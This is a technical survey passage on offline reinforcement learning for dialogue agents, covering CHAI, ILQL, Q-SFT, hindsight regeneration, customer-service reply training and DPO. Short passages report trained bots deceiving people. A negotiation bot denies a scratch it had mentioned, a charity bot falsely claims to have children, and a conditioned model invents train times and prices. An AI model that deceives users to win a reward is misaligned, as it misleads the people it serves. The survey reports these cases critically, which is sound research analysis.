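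The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the transcripts, with a placeholder for every price. They then trained a small Q-network. Its input is GPT-2's internal representation of the history and a candidate reply, together with the price and the type of message, and its output is a single value. The training target is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over five replies a′ that the language model proposed for s′

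Limiting the maximum to fluent proposals reduces extrapolation error. A conservative version adds a further term to the loss:

α · (log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded reply)), with the sum over possible replies a

This term shrinks as the recorded reply's value rises above the alternatives' values, which puts unrecorded replies at a disadvantage. A third version keeps the proposed prices close to those in the data.

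In a negotiation, the language model writes five replies, and the program draws five prices between 70% and 100% of the last price offered. The Q-network scores all 25 combinations of reply and price. Always choosing the highest score made the bot repetitive, so the program samples a combination with probability proportional to exp Q. A tenth of the list price is worth one point, so a combination whose expected sale price is higher by that amount is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

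The main test used five simulated buyers, with 200 negotiations against each. Revenue is the average sale price as a fraction of the list price, with failed deals counted as zero.

| Seller | Deals reached | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, conservative | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI, proposals only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI, regularised prices | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Older retrieval system, rewarded for long conversations | 80.4% | 0.66 |
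| Older retrieval system, rewarded for fair prices | 72.8% | 0.54 |

All three versions of CHAI did far better than the language model alone, and the choice between them mattered little. The advantage over the older system, which picks stock sentences to carry out hand-designed moves such as "counter-offer", is less clear. Four of the five simulated buyers were versions of that older system, and the fifth was a stingier variant of one of them. CHAI's strength was that it reached some deals with every buyer, whereas the older system's fairness-trained seller never reached a deal with its own copy, which pulled down its average. Against the other four buyers, the fairness-trained seller closed 91% of deals with a revenue of 0.68, compared with 86% and 0.62 for conservative CHAI.

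Sixteen people also negotiated twice with each of three bots and rated them for fluency, coherence, staying on topic and human-likeness. CHAI scored 15.8 out of 20, compared with 12.8 for GPT-2 alone and 11.3 for the retrieval system. Its largest gains over GPT-2 were in coherence and human-likeness. The study used the proposals-only version of CHAI rather than the conservative one, and a version of the retrieval system that had closed only 42% of its simulated deals. Participants rated how the conversation read, which the reward did not measure.

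The reward also did not measure honesty. In one published negotiation, the bot mentioned a small scratch on a wireless access point, then said there was no scratch when the buyer brought it up. In another, it asked $6 for some used batteries and then raised the price to $7.

### Implicit Language Q-Learning: values for single tokens

CHAI has to generate complete replies before it can compare them, while *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* estimates a value for every possible next token. In the same test, Implicit Language Q-Learning took 5 seconds per dialogue and CHAI took 12.

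ILQL runs two copies of GPT-2 during a conversation. One is a base model, fine-tuned on the recorded dialogues in the ordinary way, which supplies token probabilities π₀. The other has two kinds of output, called heads. The Q head gives a value for each token in the vocabulary, and the V head gives one value for the history so far. (There are in fact two Q heads, and training uses the lower of their estimates.) For each recorded token a after history h, training minimises two losses:

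Q loss: (r + γ · V(h′) − Q(h, a))²

V loss: |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(h, a) − V(h)

The expression 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the Q-value lies below V and 0 otherwise. Q-values above V therefore get weight τ, and those below get weight 1 − τ. The resulting V is called an expectile. With τ = 0.5, V is the average Q-value of the recorded choices, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches their highest Q-value. The method is called "implicit" because V approximates a maximum without the network ever having to evaluate a token that is missing from the data.

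For example, suppose ten recorded conversations reach the point where the customer has given the order number. In nine, the agent refers the customer to the carrier, which is worth −1, and in the other, the agent looks up the parcel, which is worth 9. Suppose also that sending a general tracking link at the start, instead of asking for the number, is worth 2.

| τ | V after the order number | Value of asking for it at the start |
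|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 8.17 | 7.17 |

The order number ranks above the link only at the last two settings, although asking for it and then looking up the parcel gives a reward of 8. The researchers tried values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on dialogue and used 0.6 on a task with Reddit comments. A very high τ is risky because V then follows whichever Q-value the network has most overestimated. The Q loss remains symmetric, so it still averages over the customer's possible replies. In principle, the optimism therefore applies to the choice of token and not to the chance of a lucky reply.

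With γ at 0.99 per token instead of Way Off-Policy's 0.5, a reward 100 tokens later still arrives at 37% of its size.

ILQL also has a conservative term, α · −log(exp Q(h, a) / Σ exp Q(h, a′)). This is the ordinary loss for next-token prediction with Q-values in place of the model's usual scores, and it pushes down the values of tokens that nobody used. In a conversation, the two copies of GPT-2 combine as

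π(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h) · exp(w · (Q(h, a) − V(h)))

The difference Q − V is the token's advantage, or how much better it is than the value expected from that history. The multiplier w corresponds to 1/β in the KL-regularised optimum. With w = 4, an advantage of 0.5 multiplies a token's relative probability by 7.4. V is the same for every token and cancels when the probabilities are normalised, so it matters only during training. The researchers also tried training a separate policy on tokens weighted by their exponentiated advantages, but this was much more sensitive to the settings.

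### Scores on pictures, word games and comments

In the main dialogue task, the model asks questions about a picture, and a simulated partner answers. The model loses one point per turn until another model can pick out the picture from the conversation. In one harder version, it loses two more points whenever the partner answers "yes" or "no". A second harder version extends this penalty to a longer list of uninformative answers.

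| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Broader penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all data | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step value estimates (τ = 0.5) | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

On the original reward, the human questions were already close to the best available, and no method gained much. ILQL helped when the reward differed from what the people in the data had been trying to do. Single-step value estimates, which only measure how well the recorded behaviour turned out, account for 94% of ILQL's improvement over fine-tuning under the yes/no penalty and 88% under the broader penalty.

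CHAI matched ILQL's score of −5.57 under the yes/no penalty. A method that conditions on the desired score scored −6.70, and a conservative Q-learner with a hard maximum over all tokens scored −7.32. The Ψ-learning update from Way Off-Policy scored −10.05, hardly better than fine-tuning, and often produced incomprehensible text. The researchers concede that more careful tuning might have helped it.

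The Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) paper includes a more direct test of multi-step value estimation, based on Wordle, a game in which a player has six attempts to guess a hidden word. In 9% of the training games, a strong player made every move. In another 45.5%, the player opened in the same way but wasted the remaining turns, so games with the strong opening usually ended badly. The rest came from a mediocre player. ILQL's Q-values were higher for the strong opening, while single-step estimates were higher for the mediocre one. However, the data included complete games by the strong player, so ILQL did not have to combine parts of different games. On games reconstructed from Twitter posts, where each wrong guess lost one point, ILQL averaged −2.13, compared with −2.23 for single-step estimates and −2.38 for filtering.

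Value estimates are also more robust than filtering when rewards are unreliable. The researchers trained models on 4 million Reddit comments, with a reward of 0 for harmless comments, −5 for moderately toxic ones and −10 for highly toxic ones. A model fine-tuned only on harmless comments averaged −0.74, while ILQL and single-step estimates both scored 0. After they randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments as harmless or highly toxic, the filtered model fell to −1.61 and the other two stayed at 0. Filtering keeps every toxic comment mislabelled as harmless, while a value estimate averages over similar comments. Toxicity judgements from 41 human raters agreed well with the automatic scores.

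### Why behaviour follows the reward only part of the way

The objectives of CHAI and ILQL contain the full numerical reward, but training does not always increase it. Five versions of CHAI, each trained on a different reward, negotiated 50 times each with a rule-based buyer. One version received ten times the sale price for a completed deal and nothing for a failed one, so its reward was proportional to revenue. It earned the lowest revenue of the five, 0.29, because it asked for 96% of the list price on average and closed only 34% of deals. The version with the heaviest penalty for failed deals earned the most, 0.68. The Q-function trained on the revenue-based reward may have overestimated how often buyers accept high prices, or the human buyers in the data may have been more patient than the rule-based buyer.

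CHAI can also choose only from replies that the language model proposes. A reply that the language model generates 1% of the time appears among five proposals in 4.9% of cases, so even a perfect Q-function can raise its probability at most fivefold. ILQL doesn't have this limit, since a large multiplier w can promote any token, but large values make the text worse. In 282 of 289 comparisons, raters found Reddit comments written with w = 4 more diverse than those written with w = 32. When trained on real upvotes, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 according to a model that predicts upvotes. Raters could not judge this task reliably, partly because many of the comments were phrases like "Yes" or "Thank you".

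The conservative term also pulls towards the data, because on its own it is lowest when the Q-values reproduce the recorded token frequencies. ILQL adds these Q-values to a base model that already imitates the data, so common replies can be favoured twice. The term protects against inflated values for unusual tokens, but it also lowers the values of rare good replies, which an improved policy needs most.

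Finally, the training target includes the network's own estimate of the next value, so it moves as the network learns, which makes results depend heavily on the settings. Under the yes/no penalty, the standard deviation of scores across settings was 0.46 for ILQL, 1.11 for CHAI and 1.98 for the Q-learner with a hard maximum. The published scores come from the best settings, which the researchers found by running the finished policies against the simulated partner. A developer who has only recorded dialogue cannot do this, so the spread may matter more to them than the best score.

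### Q-SFT: storing values in token probabilities

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) attribute the weak results of Q-learning on larger models to the moving targets and the new value heads. A value head starts with random weights, so it doesn't directly use the token probabilities from pretraining. *Q-SFT* trains those probabilities to represent values, using a weighted version of the ordinary supervised loss.

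The method scales rewards so that every total lies between 0 and 1. For a recorded token with target value v, training gives weight v to that token and spreads the remaining 1 − v evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the logging policy used a token with probability μ, the model's probability p for it settles near v · μ. A token that appears 20% of the time with a value of 0.5 ends up with a probability of about 0.10, and dividing by 0.20 recovers the value. The target is therefore

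v = r + γ · max (p(a′ | s′) / μ(a′ | s′)), over next tokens a′

A second model, fine-tuned on the same data, estimates μ. Hong and colleagues prove that, except for tokens whose value is close to zero, p lies between μ times the best attainable Q-value and that Q-value, which makes p a cautious estimate.

This caution affects rare tokens severely. In conversation, the method samples tokens in proportion to μ · exp(w · p), without dividing p by μ. Suppose a common token has μ = 0.6 and a value of 0.3, while a rare one has μ = 0.01 and a value of 0.9. Then p is about 0.18 for the common token and 0.009 for the rare one. With w = 10, the common token's weight rises sixfold and the rare token's by only 9%, so the rare token becomes less likely relative to the common one, even though its value is three times as high.

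The dialogue test was Twenty Questions, with 100,000 training conversations in which GPT-3.5 played both the guesser and the person answering. The guesser loses one point for each question that is not a correct guess. Supervised training scored −17.3, the same as the data, while ILQL scored −14.2 and Q-SFT scored −13.1. The trained models were versions of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The much larger GPT-3.5, prompted to reason before each question, scored −13.2. On Wordle, ILQL scored slightly higher than Q-SFT, at −2.08 against −2.11.

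The instability that motivated Q-SFT was easier to see outside dialogue. On six kinds of household task in a simulated environment, ILQL did worse than plain supervised training on four, while Q-SFT did better than supervised training on all six. Programs scored all of these tests, and no person talked to the models.

### Rewriting the records

None of these algorithms can combine good parts of conversations if the data contain too few of them. This is a problem for persuasion and emotional support, because most people are not very good at either. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is based on the observation that a weak reply is easier to spot once the conversation is over.

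In their method, GPT-3.5 reads a complete dialogue, picks three replies that could have been better and writes replacements. The program inserts one replacement, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 continues the conversation from there, writing both sides. A language model then assigns a reward, guided by scored examples from the original data. Untuned models simulated people as too agreeable, so the researchers also trained a version on the worst-scoring quarter of dialogues to imitate difficult people. The rewritten dialogues expanded each dataset to five times its original size, and the researchers used ILQL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the expanded data.

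The learning is offline, but much of the data now consists of a language model's predictions of how people would react. If GPT-3.5 overestimates the effect of a sad story on donors, the value estimates will too.

Fifteen people tested the charity bot. Each could donate up to $2 and keep the rest. The researchers also ran 400 conversations per method with simulated donors. In the second study, 15 users discussed a personal problem, and the reward was the drop in their negative emotion on a five-point scale.

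| Training | Donation, people | Donation, simulated | Drop in negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, best quarter of the original data | $0.31 | $0.42 | 1.1 |
| ILQL on dialogues invented from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 | 1.1 |
| Supervised, best quarter of the rewritten data | $0.35 | $0.51 | 1.4 |
| ILQL on the rewritten data | $0.57 | $0.85 | 1.7 |

The last two rows use the same rewritten data, so comparing them gives the best evidence in this line of work that value estimates improve on filtering when people judge the bots. The evidence is still thin, because donations to the best bot had a standard deviation of $0.75. Even 45 conversations would leave a standard error of 11 cents, and the bot's lead over ILQL on invented dialogues is 5 cents. The lead grows to 21 cents with simulated donors, half of whom the researchers prompted to be unfriendly or sceptical. In the support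 study, users rated the bot's helpfulness 4.2 out of 5, against 3.4 for the next best.

The reward again did not measure honesty. In a published example of an emotional appeal, the charity bot falsely told a reluctant parent that it had children of its own.

### Choosing a strategy for each turn

Another way to make value estimation easier is to reduce the number of actions. In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) study an operator who has to persuade residents to leave their homes as a wildfire approaches. At each turn, a Q-function selects one of a few persuasion styles, such as empathetic or directive, and GPT-4o-mini writes the reply in that style using retrieved examples. The researchers trained the Q-function offline with the expectile method on recorded and simulated evacuation dialogues. The reward is 1 at the end if the resident agrees to leave, and 0 otherwise.

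With so few actions, the Q-function cannot rank a nonsensical string highest, but the data still have gaps. Each training dialogue keeps one style throughout, so a policy that changes style mid-dialogue relies entirely on stitching. Each style also comes from dialogues with one particular resident, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the style was persuasive or the resident was easy to persuade.

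The results depend on whether a simulator or a person plays the resident. With simulated residents, human annotators counted 17 successes in 27 conversations for DiPS, against 22 for GPT-4o-mini with no training data and 21 for a version that retrieved examples without separating them by style. When people played the residents and decided for themselves whether to leave, DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations, the model without training data in 42 and the retrieval version in 35. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the simulator may not have behaved like real people. DiPS's lead of two conversations over the model without training data is too small to show that learning when to switch style helped.

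### A critic that writes its estimates

In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (December 2025), Hong, Liu and colleagues replaced the numerical value with text. They argue that a language model can learn from a low number that a reply was bad, but not how to improve it.

A single language model performs every step, using different prompts. It first predicts, in a short summary, how the conversation will continue after a given action and what reward will follow. To train this prediction, the method takes the next state that actually occurred, has a slowly updated copy of the model summarise what should follow from there, and merges the two into a target summary. This is the Q-learning update carried out in text, and like standard Q-learning it needs only single recorded steps. The model then turns its prediction into a critique, uses it to rewrite the action, and trains on the rewritten action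 with the ordinary supervised loss. The final reward appears in the text of the summaries, and no numerical weight scales the policy's gradient, so the effect of a larger reward depends on how the model responds to its own critique.

The summaries make training on old samples possible, but the experiments were not offline, since one version used only fresh samples and the other used equal shares of fresh and stored ones. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, the fresh-sample version solved 56% of retail customer-service tasks and the mixed version 58%, compared with 52% for PPO and 49% for GRPO. In Twenty Questions, they won 32% and 31% of games, against 24% for PPO and 26% for GRPO. GPT-5 simulated the customers and answered the questions in the game, while a check of the database and the company's rules determined whether each service task had succeeded.

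Hong and colleagues also measured how well different critics predicted success, based on the share of variation in outcomes each explained. On retail tasks, the trained text critic explained 33%, the same model without critic training 18%, and an ordinary numerical critic trained on the same conversations 41%. The researchers argue that text is still more useful for improving a policy, and cite a variant that samples several actions and keeps the one with the best critique, which solved 51% of the retail tasks. That variant also relies on written critiques, so the comparison supports the rewriting step but does not show that text is a better training signal than numbers.

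## Customer-service replies: filtering, conditioning and ranking by reward

Value estimates can link a reply to a sale several turns later, but they are hard to train. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, by Paloma Sodhi and colleagues at the call-centre software company ASAPP, tests simpler methods on a smaller problem: suggesting what a human customer-service agent should say next. Each suggestion gets its own score, so training doesn't require assigning credit across turns.

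### A reward for saying roughly the same thing

A suggested reply only has to be close enough in meaning for the customer-service agent to click on it, so the researchers wanted to score the whole reply instead of matching it word by word with teacher forcing.

Asking people to judge every suggestion would be expensive, so Sodhi and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. BERTScore represents each token as a vector that depends on the surrounding words, matches it to the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities. A suggestion received a reward of 1 if its BERTScore against the human reply was at least 0.6, and 0 otherwise. They chose the cut-off by judging which replies were close enough in meaning, and named the reward BERTClick.

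The experiments used three collections of task-oriented dialogue. ABCD has about 10,000 retail customer-service conversations, MultiWoz 2.2 has about 10,000 conversations on topics such as hotels and trains, and TaskMaster-3 has 23,789 about cinema tickets. Most experiments used DistilGPT2, a GPT-2 variant with 82 million parameters.

For each dataset, the researchers first trained a base model on the human conversations in the ordinary way. The model then wrote five replies to each conversation history, and the researchers scored these and the human reply. They then trained the model further on this fixed set of scored replies. Most of the data therefore came from the model they were about to train, unlike the Way Off-Policy records, which came from dozens of different chatbots.

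The human reply always passes, because it is compared with itself. On ABCD, about 28% of the base model's test replies passed. At that rate, an average of 2.4 of the six replies to each history would pass, and human replies would make up 42% of the passing set, up from 17% of the full set.

### Two ways to use a yes-or-no label

Filtered fine-tuning trains only on replies that passed the filter, so it makes the base model's frequent bad replies less likely only by making other replies more likely.

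Conditioning trains the model on failed replies as well as successful ones. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for video games and simulated robots. Its model is trained on sequences of states, actions and "returns-to-go", the total reward still to come, and learns to predict the actions. To use it, a developer enters a high desired return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. A customer-service suggestion has only one reward, at the end, so Sodhi and colleagues needed only two labels, one for replies that passed and one for those that failed. At test time, they always supplied the label for a pass.

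With this kind of label, the two methods have the same ideal result. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that conditioning reweights the logging policy μ. For a reply y to history x with a binary reward r, their formula becomes

π(y | x, r = 1) = μ(y | x) · P(r = 1 | x, y) / P(r = 1 | x)

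The right-hand side is also the share of y among the recorded replies that passed, and filtered fine-tuning imitates this distribution. The pass probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because different agents would answer the same history differently.

The formula increases the reward but does not maximise it. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the good action appears in 10% of the records and succeeds 90% of the time, while the bad action appears in 90% and succeeds 10% of the time. Multiplying frequency by success rate gives 0.09 for both, so the conditioned policy picks each action half the time. Its success rate is 50%, up from 18% in the records, but always choosing the good action would give 90%.

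With limited data, the methods can differ. Conditioning lets the model learn from failed replies, which still contain grammar, product names and the usual order of a service call, but the model then has to learn two kinds of behaviour instead of one. Sodhi and colleagues expected conditioning to do better only if the failures contain something useful that the base model doesn't already know. Neither method uses how far a reply's BERTScore is from the threshold, so a reply scoring 0.61 is treated the same as a perfect match but differently from one scoring 0.59.

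### Why value estimates may add little within one reply

The researchers also expected ILQL's token-by-token value estimates to have little advantage here. Stitching works only if two records pass through the same state, and within a reply the state includes every word written so far. A reply that starts with "May I" and one that starts with "Could you" never reach the same state, even if they end identically, so ILQL cannot stitch them together.

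This argument holds exactly only for a learner that treats every history separately, which a neural network does not. Still, a reply is scored within a few dozen tokens, so there is much less to gain than in a ten-turn negotiation. Sodhi and colleagues present the tree structure as a hypothesis and do not test it separately.

### Higher scores on three datasets

The table gives the average reward (the share of suggestions that pass) after training on 20% or 80% of the fixed data. The "All replies" control trains on both passing and failing replies, without labels.

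| Training | ABCD, 20% | ABCD, 80% | MultiWoz, 20% | MultiWoz, 80% | TaskMaster, 20% | TaskMaster, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| All replies | 0.269 | 0.285 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.438 | 0.450 |
| Filtering | 0.281 | 0.307 | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.431 | 0.453 |
| Conditioning | 0.299 | 0.321 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.436 | 0.460 |

With 80% of the data, both methods beat the base model and the control on every dataset. On ABCD, conditioning raised the reward from 0.276 to 0.321 and filtering to 0.307. The gains on TaskMaster were small, and with 20% of the data all three kinds of further training scored below the base model.

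Some of the improvement came from further training alone, without the reward. On MultiWoz, the control, which was trained further on unselected replies, accounts for 0.033 of filtering's gain of 0.049. On ABCD, the base version of GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) scored 0.278, the control 0.309, filtering 0.331 and conditioning 0.334, so further training again accounts for more than half the improvement. One possible reason is that this later stage trained the model only on the replies and not on the conversation histories. Selection or labelling added about 0.02 to 0.04 on ABCD.

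For the human evaluation, five annotators each rated 20 ABCD examples from 1 to 3. They judged how similar each suggestion was to the human reply and how relevant it was to the conversation.

| Training | Similarity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.98 | 2.62 |
| Filtering | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Conditioning | 2.36 | 2.85 |

Both methods' improvements over the base model were statistically significant, although only one person rated each example. The relevance ratings are better evidence of useful suggestions than the similarity ratings, because a reply can be relevant without matching what the agent wrote. Conditioning raised relevance by 0.23 and similarity by 0.38. In one example, a customer who wanted an out-of-stock item had already said they weren't sure of their account ID. The base model and the filtered model asked for the ID anyway, while the conditioned model offered to write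 a report to the purchasing department, as the human agent had done.

### When the discarded replies matter

Sodhi and colleagues found that conditioning had a clear advantage when data were scarce and that filtering caught up as the dataset grew. The average rewards show this most clearly on MultiWoz, where conditioning led filtering by 0.020 with 20% of the data and trailed it by 0.008 with 80%. Conditioning's lead narrowed only slightly on ABCD and did not narrow on TaskMaster.

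Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern outside language. On simulated robots with plentiful data, imitating the best 10% of the records scored 56.7 and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. On the video game Breakout, with only 1% of the available data, imitating the best 10% scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5. Imitating all of that 1% scored 138.9, so the strict filter had removed too much.

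Later work is less favourable to conditioning when the only reward comes at the end. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) recommended conditioning for such tasks after comparing it with Q-learning and with imitation of all the data. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the comparison in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* and added filtering, which scored 78.2 on simulated walking and running tasks, against 75.4 for conditioning. They argue that a success-or-failure label only identifies the good records, which a filter already does. The model trained on filtered data was also about half the size of the conditioned one and trained about three times as fast.

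How well filtering works also depends on the cut-off. As Sodhi and colleagues raised the BERTScore cut-off, performance rose and then fell. At a cut-off of 0, the model trains on all its own replies, good and bad, while at 1 only the human replies remain and the result is close to the base model.

### Choosing among the base model's replies

In a separate test, the base model generated a set of replies and each trained model selected the one it scored highest. The researchers evaluated ILQL only in this role, because it was better at ranking replies than at generating them.

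| Ranker | ABCD | TaskMaster |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.251 | 0.388 |
| Filtering | 0.266 | 0.426 |
| Conditioning | 0.257 | 0.442 |
| ILQL | 0.285 | 0.439 |

On ABCD, ILQL improved on the base model's choices by 0.034, while conditioning improved on them by only 0.006. Value estimates can therefore be useful even where there is nothing to stitch together, because learning which finished replies tend to pass is enough for ranking. On TaskMaster, conditioning did slightly better than ILQL. Ranking was less effective than training the model that writes the replies, since the conditioned model scored 0.321 on ABCD and 0.460 on TaskMaster when it wrote its own.

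### Fresh samples

The researchers also tested PPO, which generates new replies throughout training instead of relying on the fixed dataset. In these runs, PPO scored 0.274 on ABCD, against 0.276 for the base model and 0.314 for conditioning. It scored higher than the base model on MultiWoz (0.147 against 0.130) and TaskMaster (0.452 against 0.446), but conditioning scored higher still on both. An epoch of training took 1.95 hours with PPO, 1.24 with conditioning and 0.48 with filtering.

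This is weak evidence against online training. PPO's reward on ABCD depended on the strength of the KL penalty (0.259, 0.274 and 0.279 at three settings), and the models were small even for 2023. The offline methods also trained on a human reply to every dialogue history, and that reply always passed, while PPO learned only from the model's own replies, most of which earned no reward.

A fairer test keeps the method and changes only the samples. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) repeats conditioning in a loop. In each round, the model writes replies under the label for the highest reward, and a program scores them and sorts the whole pool into equal-sized groups by reward. The model then trains on every group with that group's label, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, a second round with fresh samples would raise the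 good action's share from 50% to 90%.

Lu and colleagues used the method to make GPT-2 less toxic. On their validation prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts was 3.5% with the full loop and 18.3% when all the samples came from the original model. Training only on the highest-reward group reduced that chance further, to 1.4%, but the share of distinct word pairs in the text fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to that group. Any strict filter carries this risk, although the comparison on customer-service replies showed no loss of fluency.

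Sodhi and colleagues ran a version of Quark on 20% of the ABCD data, collecting new replies at every epoch. It matched conditioning on the fixed dataset at first and did better by the fifth and last epoch. They expect the benefit to vary between tasks, because new samples help less when the base model's replies already include enough good ones.

Fresh samples showed a larger advantage in later experiments with larger models. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on opening messages from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, using a reward model to score its replies. On AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4, the starting model won 27% of comparisons. Preference optimisation on a fixed set of replies raised this to 53%, and the same method with new samples at every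 step raised it to 83%. GRPO, which also uses new samples, reached 75%. Refreshing the samples only every ten steps gave 82%, so most of the benefit did not require fully online training. These experiments cover single replies that a program can score, like the customer-service suggestions, and do not show how to obtain fresh reactions from customers.

### What resemblance to a human reply leaves out

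A human agent often knows things that the model doesn't. In one MultiWoz example, a customer asked for the departure time and price of their train, and the agent gave 9:24 and £80.80. The conditioned model, which could not look up the booking, answered in the same form with 22:40 and £23.60. A reward based on similarity to the agent's reply can therefore favor specific answers that the model had no way to check.

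Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, measured this problem at T-Tech. About a quarter of the factual claims in its operators' replies lacked full support in the records and documents available to the company's language-model support agent. When the researchers rewarded the agent only for reproducing operators' claims that it could in principle have verified, a judge still flagged 77% of its text answers for unsupported statements or broken rules. Rewarding only claims that the agent's own searches supported reduced the figure to 25%, but fewer answers met the customer's need.

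They also tested whether sounding more like the operators helped customers. One version of the agent earned extra reward for following the operators' answer templates, and it won 74% of decided comparisons on how well its answers matched them. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the version without that reward closed 84.4%. A closed conversation does not guarantee a solved problem, but the result suggests that resemblance to operators is not a reliable measure of good service.

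Similarity can still be a useful reward when the reference answers are good. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences, on pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. With five reference answers from language models, BLEU agreed with people's choices 74% of the time, close to the 77% and 78% of two trained reward models. With a single reference from a weak model, agreement fell to 61%, below the 65% from always choosing the longer answer. BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when both used one strong reference. The customer-service reward also relied on a single reference, from whichever agent took the call.

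Turning the similarity into a yes-or-no label loses more information. Lu and colleagues found that sorting replies into more reward groups reduced toxicity further but made the language slightly worse. Finer labels might also have helped with customer service, although they would still measure how close a reply is to one person's wording.

The reward also covers only a single reply. Each training example starts from a history that people wrote, and training doesn't include a customer's response to the model's own suggestion. A question that settles the problem at once earns the same reward as one that adds three turns if both resemble what the agent wrote. Sodhi and colleagues fed the filtered model's MultiWoz replies to a program that extracts the details of a booking. The program recovered every detail 47.4% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the base model's replies and 56.5% for the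 human ones. In this test too, the customer's lines stayed as recorded, regardless of the model's replies.

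## Direct preference optimisation: learning from comparisons instead of scores

The customer-service experiments reduced each reply's score to a pass or a fail. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses labels that record which of two replies to the same history is better. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on summaries, film reviews and 170,000 dialogues between people and an AI assistant. Each dialogue ended in two alternative replies, one of which a person had preferred. DPO needs no separate reward model or new samples, and its training loop is almost the same as ordinary supervised learning.

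### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the KL-regularised optimum, which gives each reply a probability of π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the best policy π*:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it. However, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same history x, so the term with Z(x) cancels. If w is the preferred reply and l the rejected one,

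P(w beats l) = σ(β · log(π*(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β · log(π*(l | x) / π₀(l | x)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the policy π that they are training, and choose π to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β · log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β · log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)))

The quantity β · log(π/π₀) is called the implicit reward. In the parcel example, the optimum raised the probability of reply C from 0.1 to 0.343 and of reply B from 0.3 to 0.379. With β = 0.5, their implicit rewards are 0.62 and 0.12. These differ by 0.5, as do the true rewards of 1 and 0.5.

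Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to σ(implicit reward of the rejected reply − implicit reward of the preferred reply). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, and falls to 0.12 once the preferred reply's implicit reward is higher by 2. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly therefore have little further effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, the model's text degenerated.

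### What happens to the size of the reward

Suppose a scorer gives two replies 9 and 1, and another two 5.1 and 5.0. If the developer marks the higher-scoring reply as the winner, both pairs get the same label, so a difference of 0.1 has the same influence as a difference of 8. The loss also keeps falling as the preferred reply's lead grows. If the label never varies, the best fit for both pairs is therefore an infinite lead, whatever the value of β, and only the end of training or the limits of the network keep the lead finite.

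Labels can preserve the size of the score difference if the developer draws them at random from the Bradley-Terry model. The reply with 9 points then beats the one with 1 point with probability σ(8), or about 0.9997, and the reply with 5.1 beats the one with 5.0 with probability σ(0.1), or about 0.525. For a pair in which the better reply wins with frequency p, the loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward is log(p/(1 − p)). For these two pairs, that equals the original score differences of 8 and 0.1.

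Recovering the gap this way takes many labels. The weaker reply in the first pair wins only about once in 3,000 comparisons. For the second pair, 1,600 labels would put the observed frequency only about two standard errors above 50%. A network can pool labels from similar pairs, so annotators don't have to repeat one comparison thousands of times. With one label per pair, however, the estimate depends entirely on that pooling.

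A developer who has the scores doesn't need to convert them into random labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses "reward distillation" methods, which train on the difference between two rewards, and proves that they converge faster than DPO when the rewards are noise-free. Another variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), stops the lead from growing without limit by setting a fixed target for it. This limits the damage from labels that never vary, but the target is the same whether the score gap is 8 or 0.1.

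### Why offline training can miss its own target

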